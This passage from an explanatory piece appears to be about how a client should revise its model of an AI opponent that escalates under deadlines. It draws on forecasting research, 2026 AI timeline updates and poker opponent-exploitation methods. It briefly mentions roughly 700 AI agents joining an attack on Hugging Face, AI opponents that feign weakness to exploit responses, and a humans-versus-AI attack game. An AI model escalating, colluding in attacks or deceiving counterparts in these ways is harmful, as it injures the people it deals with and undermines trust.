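Participants in the third experiment also changed their predictions 42% more often than Bayes' rule required, whereas those in the first mostly moved their estimates too little. Advisers may therefore revise their answers more readily when a client asks whether the opponent has changed than when it asks for a probability.

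Wang, Wu and Wu's *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2025) found the same pattern of over- and underreaction in people who did the task in a brain scanner. The journal's assessment notes that other mechanisms could produce this pattern, such as a pull towards the average of the settings that participants had seen. Under either explanation, a client would probably overreact to one odd log entry from a system that has not changed for a year, and underreact to a clear transcript from a system that its owner replaces every month.

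Practice helps only a little. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, gave each of 240 students 20 sequences in a single setting and told them after each one when the switch had occurred. Across the whole experiment, 43 of 48 comparisons between settings went in the direction that system neglect predicts, and 40 still did in the last four sequences. Compared with what they would have earned by following Bayes' rule, 55% of participants improved over time, which is not reliably more than half.

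Participants learned mostly in settings where each ball was very informative. In other settings, the feedback could mislead them, because a reaction that suited one sequence often did badly on the next. In one example, the best reaction to one sequence would have earned between −$0.64 and $0.77 on others. A client would find learning even harder, because nobody tells it afterwards whether its opponent really changed. It should therefore write down q and the likelihood ratio and do the calculation. Li and colleagues also suggest keeping better records and waiting for a set period before reacting to signs of change.

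### Small steps and jumps

Research on real forecasts seems to favour caution. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied a four-year tournament in which people made over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The main analysis covers 515 forecasters. The table gives their average Brier scores, which measure the error of a probability forecast from 0 (best) to 2 (worst).

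| | Frequent updates | Infrequent updates |
|---|---|---|
| **Small updates** | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| **Large updates** | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed the estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. The "superforecasters", whom the organisers picked from the top 2% and put into teams, made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time.

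The client should not deliberately make its updates smaller. When Atanasov and colleagues simulated updates that were up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Updates that were 20% to 30% larger made them 0.3% more accurate. Small updates were mainly a sign that a person's first forecast had been good and needed little correction. Frequent updating was unrelated to the quality of the first forecast, but it was the best predictor of the quality of the last one. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse. The client should therefore review the evidence often and use the likelihood ratio to decide how much to update.

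Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are much more common. They doubt that this undermines their findings about politics, because the tournament included questions on the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis. Tournament questions also list every possible answer, often just yes and no. A forecaster may give the true answer too low a probability but can't leave it out the way the client's original model left out the true type.

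If the true type is already in the model, Bayes' rule usually leads to it in modest steps. In the client's original model, a run of escalations raises the forecast from 16% to 25%, 34%, 38% and 39.5%. These steps are right if the opponent is an opportunist, but the forecast can never reach the 80% rate of a deadline-sensitive opponent.

Once the client adds the deadline-sensitive type, its forecast of escalation in the next round with a deadline should jump. The new forecast is about 73% if the type had a prior of 5%, and about 67% if it had a prior of 1%. Both figures use the ten rounds with deadlines and the five without, and average over possible escalation rates. The client should make the full revision at once, because it already has the evidence and spreading the change over several months would only keep the forecast wrong for longer.

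A jump needs more support than a step because it replaces one of the model's assumptions. Before making a jump, the client should check that the observation is real and that every old type fails the test of absolute fit. After the jump, the client can go back to updating in steps.

### When a forecast keeps moving in one direction

Revising a forecast in the same direction month after month is not by itself irrational, though it can make the forecaster look slow to accept the evidence. A rational forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it, weighted by how likely each one is, but it doesn't have to be equally likely to rise and fall.

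Suppose the client knows that its opponent has a 10% chance of escalating in each round. The probability of at least one escalation in the next ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. After a quiet round, nine remain and the forecast falls to 61%. After an escalation, it rises to 100%. The average of the possible new forecasts is 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 100%, which is still 65%. The next revision therefore has a 90% chance of being downward, but lowering the forecast in advance would not make it more accurate. In about a third of cases, the opponent stays quiet throughout and the forecast falls ten times in a row.

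The same thing happens when the client doesn't know the opponent's type. In the original model, the forecast chance of escalation in the next round is 16%. A quiet round, which has a probability of 84%, would lower the forecast to 14%, and an escalation would raise it to 25%. The forecast will probably fall in small steps, with an occasional larger rise.

A drift does indicate a mistake if the forecaster could have predicted its average size. A client that moves only half as far as Bayes' rule requires will tend to revise in the same direction again later. An analyst would need many resolved forecasts to detect this, because a single series of forecasts is not enough. The analyst could then check, for instance, whether events the client called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time.

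### How much many copies of one system can show

The client can also move its forecast too far by counting the same evidence several times. If any two of n observations have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent observations. They are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With ρ at 0.5, 700 agents count as about two. Adding more copies barely helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.1, the same 700 agents count as about ten.

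To estimate ρ, the client can calculate the share of variation in behaviour that comes from differences between AI systems rather than from chance within each one. Suppose half of all AI systems would join an attack 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. The variance between systems is 0.35², or 0.1225, and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives a ρ of about 0.5. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face were in contact with one another, which would tend to raise the correlation.

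If the 700 copies run separately, they give a precise estimate of how often their own system joins such an attack in that situation. They provide very little evidence about how often AI systems in general would do so, because they are all copies of one system.

The correction would have made a large difference if the client's ten rounds had been ten parallel disputes with opponents that shared one AI system. With ρ at 0.5, ten observations count as about 1.8 independent ones. As a rough approximation, the client can shrink the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in the same proportion. This reduces the combined ratio in favour of the opportunist from 29,000 to about 6.5, and the posterior from 99.99% to 62%.

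### Reviews on a schedule and reviews after a surprise

The client can update the probabilities of the types already in its model after every round. Rebuilding the model takes much more work and judgement, so the client needs a rule for when to do it. It can review the model on fixed dates, after a surprise, or both.

In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tentatively plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. The update mostly re-estimated the existing model with newer data and a faster growth rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

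The next review, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), came out late, in August, and rebuilt part of the model. The old version extrapolated from the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, although nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. The new version adds two methods, one that extrapolates from how much AI speeds up programmers and one that extrapolates from the revenue of AI companies. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. A scheduled review gives forecasters an occasion to fix a known weakness without waiting for a dramatic event.

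Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their agreement provides about as much evidence as one and a half independent methods would.

On 5 November, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself. This surprise prompted Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to revise their forecast five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than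 on the best human ones working without AI. Kokotajlo, who was the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group acknowledges that it published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but thinks it very unlikely that these undermine the main conclusions.

Outsiders can't fully check the evidence behind this jump. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important data from their report. METR's range for the speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. Several well-known forecasters raised the alarm in the same few weeks, but to the extent that they were responding to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence.

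Critics have called the revision both too late and too large. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says METR's figure should not have been a great surprise, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that many forecasters should have revised months before, and worries that some are now overreacting. Both criticisms can be true, since someone who ignores many small signals may then overreact to one striking report. Naam objects to the forecasts themselves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing.

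All three of the group's revisions in 2026 moved to earlier dates, but that alone is weak evidence that the forecasters were too slow to revise. If earlier and later moves were equally likely each time, three earlier moves in a row would happen one time in eight. Also, the averaging rule applies to the probability of reaching a milestone by a fixed date, not to the median date, which can drift predictably even for a rational forecaster.

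The client can compare the two approaches using the payoffs in its own game. If there is one round with a deadline each week and the opponent becomes deadline-sensitive just after a quarterly review, a client that waits for the next review may stand firm for 13 rounds before it notices, losing 1 a round compared with settling, or 13 in total. But more frequent testing produces more false alarms, and the client loses 0.4 a round if a false alarm makes it settle with a restrained opponent. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each test, 12 independent tests a year give an 11% chance of at least one, compared with 4% for four tests.

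A sensible compromise is to update probabilities constantly, review the whole model on fixed dates, and choose in advance which events will bring a review forward:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An ordinary round | Update the probabilities of the existing types |
| A fixed review date | Re-estimate the rates and payoffs, test every type, and work on known weaknesses |
| A new AI version or new instructions | Check whether the old estimates still apply |
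| A failed test of absolute fit | Check the record, then look for a missing type or a wrong structure |
| A move that the model doesn't list | Confirm the move and add it to the game |

The client should also let reassuring surprises, such as an unusually long period without incidents, trigger an early review. If only alarming news can do so, the client will quickly make the model more pessimistic and be slower to reverse those revisions. An early review should consider all the evidence, because the event that prompted it may be misleading.

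### How long an estimate lasts

An estimate of how an AI system behaves can go out of date quickly. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year, AI systems would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote on 5 March that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". On the same measure, the best result had risen from about five hours to about 12 with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

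Cotra's forecast for the year had held for seven weeks. The new measurement had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the lower end was barely above the old model's result, and she warned against taking the exact figure literally. The need to discount such a noisy measurement conflicts with the need to expect change in an unstable setting.

The client may not have time to finish testing one version of its opponent's system. Its stricter test of the deadline-sensitive type required 15 rounds with a deadline, which would take 15 weeks at one a week. If the opponent upgrades after the same interval as between those two Anthropic releases, it will install a new version after about 11 weeks, and the client's results would then combine two versions. The client could avoid this by running many trials within a few days on a copy of the current version, if it can get one.

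A new version does not make the old estimate worthless. The escalation is more likely to continue if it came mainly from instructions that the owner has kept than if it came from the old version's training. The client can express its uncertainty as s, the probability that the behaviour has carried over. If it hasn't, the client can treat the new version like an unfamiliar opponent, for which its revised model forecast a 22.4% chance of escalation under a deadline. The new forecast is then

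0.8s + 0.224(1 − s).

If s is 50%, the forecast is about 51%, so the client should still settle when there is a deadline. The forecast falls below 30% only if s is less than about 13%. The client can therefore keep its policy after most upgrades while it tests the new version, even though its estimate of 80% is no longer reliable.

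## Choosing what to do before the revised model is tested

The client's stricter test of the deadline-sensitive type needs fifteen rounds with a deadline, and the client has to act before they are finished. Its old model has failed the test of absolute fit, and nearly all the support for its revised model comes from the rounds that suggested it. The client can keep the old advice, follow the revised model, or make the minimax choice, the option with the best worst case. The table shows the value of standing firm on each basis. Settling is always worth 0.4.

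| Basis for the decision | Round with a deadline | Round without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.20, so settle | 0.20, so settle |
| Revised model | −0.58, so settle | 0.79, so stand firm |
| Worst case | −1, so settle | −1, so settle |

The client should settle when there is a deadline, whichever basis it uses. It only has to choose between them for rounds without one.

Keeping the old advice avoids the drawbacks of changing course and the risk of reacting to a coincidence. These are good reasons to keep a policy while its model is in doubt, but they matter less once the model has failed. The 0.20 figure describes an opportunist, and the client no longer believes it faces one. The old model would also lead to worse advice later, because after another 16 quiet rounds its forecast would fall below 30% and the client would stand firm even under a deadline.

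The revised model is the client's best description of the evidence. If it is right, settling in a round without a deadline gives up 0.39. But settling is the minimax choice, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of what the opponent will do.

### How much trust the revised model needs

Let p be the probability that the revised model is right about rounds without a deadline. If it is wrong, assume the worst, that the opponent escalates every time. Standing firm is then the better choice when

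0.79p − (1 − p) ≥ 0.4,

which means that p must be at least 1.4/1.79, or 78%. This is the client's old rule in another form, because at 78% trust the overall chance of escalation is 30%.

The client can't use the new type's 98% posterior as p, because it measures only relative fit. The client has to judge p, and how high it needs to be depends on what they expect to happen if the model is wrong.

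| If the revised model is wrong, the opponent escalates in | Standing firm is then worth | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of rounds | 0.2 | 34% |
| 80% of rounds | −0.6 | 72% |
| Every round | −1 | 78% |

The five quiet rounds are strong evidence against the last two rows, unless the opponent has since changed its system or is hiding its intentions. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that an opponent may play one way at first to mislead, then take advantage of whoever responds to that pattern.

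### Partial trust in a model

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, developed a way to act on a model without trusting it completely. They imagine a player who has studied an earlier version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. The player solves a modified game that begins with a hidden random draw, in which the opponent must follow the fitted model with probability p and otherwise can choose its best reply to the player's strategy. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response.

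A restricted Nash response is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and the best response to the model when p is 1. The best response earns the most if the model is right but may lose heavily if it is wrong. Johanson and colleagues measure this risk by exploitability, which is how far a strategy's worst-case result falls below what an equilibrium strategy guarantees. They prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability can earn more against the model than a restricted Nash response.

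They tested the method on two-player Texas Hold'em poker. For each of seven poker programs, they computed a best response and a restricted Nash response, choosing p so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 of them per hand. Each strategy played against its target, the other six programs, and a near-equilibrium program. The table gives the winnings for one target, PsOpti4, in millibets per hand.

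| Strategy | Against PsOpti4 | Average against the other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 |
| Restricted Nash response to PsOpti4 | 85 | 37 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 36 | 59 |

The restricted response kept 62% of the best response's winnings against its target and made a profit against the others. If those others are equally likely, it is the best of the three strategies for a player who thinks the chance of facing PsOpti4 is between about 31% and 80%. These limits are rough, because the results involving PsOpti4 are accurate only to about 20 millibets. Against programs other than its target, each of the seven restricted responses won less on average than the near-equilibrium strategy, though sometimes only slightly less. Staying close to equilibrium is therefore the better choice for a player who has no idea which opponent to expect.

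Another of their experiments is closer to the client's situation. In matches of 1,000 hands, an adaptive program chose among four prepared strategies against two programs that had not been used to prepare them. It won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did when the four were restricted responses, but performed poorly when they were best responses.

Johanson and colleagues typically fitted each model to 5 million hands, while the client has 15 rounds. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that the method needs many observations and can fit the opponent model too closely.

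The client's game also has only two options, so the client cannot reduce its worst-case loss without reducing its expected gain by the same proportion. For example, standing firm in half of its rounds without a deadline halves both. A third option could help, such as contesting only part of the dispute. Suppose this is worth 0.7 if the opponent stays quiet and 0 if it escalates. Its gain over settling would then be 58% of the gain from standing firm fully, and its worst-case loss would be 29% as large. It would be the best of the three options when the client's trust in the revised model is between about 64% and 86%.

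Poker is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent's best reply is always the worst case for the player. The dispute is not zero-sum. Under the payoffs used earlier to explain the opponent's behaviour, the opponent loses 1 by escalating against a client that stands firm, so its best reply to a firm client would be to stay quiet. A client that relied on this prediction would stand firm even under a deadline, although the opponent escalated in eight of ten rounds against a client that never gave way. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* proposes a method for games that are not zero-sum. The player sets its confidence in the prediction separately from the worst-case loss it will accept.

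### Measuring the exposure before acting

When p is fixed, the player's exposure depends on the opponent and the fitted model. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) sets a limit on exposure instead. Its program searches for habits that differ clearly from equilibrium play and models the opponent using the smallest deviation that fits the data. It then computes restricted responses for several values of p, measures the worst case for each, and uses only those within the limit.

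The experiments mainly used Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker, with 24 opponents, matches of 800 hands and a limit of 0.15 chips per hand.

| Method | Average gain per hand late in the match | Largest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Best response in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| No full response until winnings prove the model | 0.034 | Not measured |

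Playing the full best response half the time earned slightly more but left the player almost 14 times as exposed. The program that waited for proof kept paying for experiments and lost money overall against three opponents. Li and Huang's method was still slow to act when an opponent's mistakes were small and spread over many decisions. It acted against only 1 of 12 such opponents after 800 hands and 7 of 12 after 5,000.

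Another test used an opponent that pretends to be weak until the program responds, then plays the most damaging reply. That strategy cost the program 0.009 chips per hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

The limit holds even when the fitted model is wrong, because the program checks its strategy against every reply in the game. But if the client's opponent can do something worse than escalate that the game leaves out, −1 is not the true worst case.

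### When exploitation carries no risk

A player can sometimes exploit an opponent without accepting any expected loss. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed when this is possible in repeated zero-sum games. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that the opponent has to give the player a "gift" by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. The player then expects more than the game guarantees.

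The player adds up these gifts and plays an exploitative strategy only when the most it could lose by doing so is no greater than the total so far. To avoid mistaking luck for a gift, the player assumes that the opponent would have made the most damaging choices consistent with the moves the player saw.

A player can't always exploit an opponent without risk. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent, even one that always plays rock. The opponent's mistakes therefore never give that player a gift, meaning an average result better than breaking even. A player who switches to paper risks losing if the opponent changes moves.

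The client is in the same position. Settling gives the client a payoff of 0.4 whatever the opponent does, so a client that settles never builds up a surplus to risk. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) uses a slightly looser standard and shows how to exploit weak play in repeated zero-sum games with "essentially no expected risk".

The client can use a similar idea if it is willing to risk one escalation. In rounds without a deadline, it stands firm as long as its total is at least what it would have been if the client had always settled. Compared with settling, a quiet round gains it 0.6 and an escalation loses it 1.4. It stops standing firm as soon as it falls behind, so it can never end more than 1.4 behind.

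| Ten rounds without a deadline | Expected gain over settling if the revised model is right | Largest possible loss compared with settling |
|---|---|---|
| Stand firm every time | 3.9 | 14 |
| Stand firm until behind | About 3.0 | 1.4 |

With this rule, the trust the client needs falls from 78% to about 32%, even if the alternative is an opponent that always escalates. The 78% threshold applies to a single round, or to a client that will not change course. A deceptive opponent could still wait until the client was well ahead and then take back what the client had won.

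*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies a similar limit to experiments. Every move a player makes to learn about its opponent must keep the worst-case expected payoff above a fixed minimum. This limit is useful to the client if settling ends the round before the opponent has to choose, because the client can then learn from real rounds only by standing firm.

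### Finding the assumptions that would break the plan

RAND developed two planning methods for cases where nobody can give a reliable probability that a model is right. In robust decision making, analysts test a proposed plan under many combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, then change the plan or choose one that works acceptably under more of them. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using this method to find a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies for reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

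The client plans to settle when there is a deadline and otherwise stand firm. Without a deadline, standing firm beats settling only when the chance of escalation, a, is below 0.6/(1 + D), where D is the damage from an escalation.

| Damage from an escalation | Highest chance of escalation at which standing firm is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 (the client's estimate) | 30% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 10% |

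The plan can therefore fail even if the client is right about the opponent. If an escalation does five times the expected damage, the client should settle even though the opponent escalates only about 10% of the time. The client may learn more from checking its estimate of the damage than from refining its estimate of how the opponent behaves.

Assumption-based planning starts with the assumptions behind an existing plan. RAND developed it for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps, which the client could apply as follows:

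1. **Identify the important assumptions.** An assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly were it false. The client assumes that escalation is rare without a deadline, that it knows about every deadline in advance, and that the damage from an escalation is close to its estimate.
2. **Find the ones that could fail during the life of the plan.** The planner asks what could happen, not what is most likely to happen. For instance, the opponent might announce a deadline halfway through a round.
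3. **Define signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
4. **Choose shaping actions.** These help to keep an assumption true, or make it fail if that would be better. The client could ask the opponent to agree that neither side will set a deadline without a week's notice.
5. **Choose hedging actions.** These prepare for an assumption's failure. The client could keep a draft settlement ready to sign in case a deadline appears without warning.

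Dewar and colleagues give the example of the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that depended on gas prices staying high. Shell's planners saw that prices could collapse if better relations with the Soviet Union led European countries to drop an informal limit on Soviet gas and oil. They therefore watched for Soviet reformers and named Mikhail Gorbachev as a possible leader of reform before he came to power. The example shows how a signpost works, but it is weak evidence that the method leads to better decisions. Dewar and colleagues had no details of how Shell responded, and they concede that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

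A good signpost is unambiguous and difficult to fake. One escalation without a deadline is too ambiguous, because a deadline-sensitive opponent would still escalate in 10% of such rounds. The client could write down these two triggers before the next round:

- **Stop standing firm** if escalations make up more than 30% of the rounds without a deadline since the plan began. The client has then fallen behind what settling would have paid. One escalation is enough in the first three rounds, and two are enough in the first six. If the revised model is right, there is still about a 31% chance that this happens within ten rounds, compared with 90% for an opportunist.
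- **Resume standing firm** only if a copy of the opponent's current AI system escalates in at most three of twenty new trials without a deadline. A system that escalates 10% of the time would pass 87% of the time, and an opportunist 1.6% of the time. The client then starts the count for the first trigger again from zero.

The first trigger has a high rate of false alarms because it is meant to limit losses, not to prove the model wrong. The client should keep both thresholds private, since an opponent that knew them could stay just below them.

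### When caution is costly or provocative

Planning for the worst can sacrifice many points. If the revised model is right, a client that settles in 50 rounds without a deadline gives up nearly 20 points, even after accounting for the roughly five escalations it would have faced by standing firm. The 0.4 it receives is also not guaranteed, because an opponent that learns that the client always settles may demand better terms.

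Some researchers respond by relaxing the definition of safety. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) calls the traditional standard "overly rigorous", because strategies are often exploitable even when they aren't designed to exploit anyone. Jeary and Turrini require only that a new strategy's worst case be no worse than the current strategy's. This makes sense if the current strategy is reasonably safe. But a client who already stands firm under every deadline could call that policy safe by this standard, because its worst case is already −1.

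A limit on total losses is better for the client because it keeps most of the expected gain and requires less trust in the model. The client can also leave out worst cases that the evidence has made very unlikely, provided it has checked that the opponent still uses the same system.

Worst-case reasoning can also cause the conflict it is meant to guard against. In the game between humans and AIs, peace is an equilibrium once trade raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 6,000. But a player who looks only at the worst case still attacks, because attacking brings at least 1,000 while restraint could bring nothing. If both players reason this way, they fight and get 1,000 each. In the client's dispute, the minimax choice is peaceful only because the safest option happens to be a settlement.

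This problem comes partly from the options available. Suppose both sides build defences, such as secure backups, that raise the payoff for holding back while being attacked from 0 to 1,500 and leave the other payoffs unchanged. The worst outcome of holding back is now better than the worst outcome of attacking, so even the most cautious player holds back. This works only if each side can see that the other's defences are not preparations for an attack. An analyst who must advise before testing a new model should look first for precautions that limit the damage without threatening the other side.
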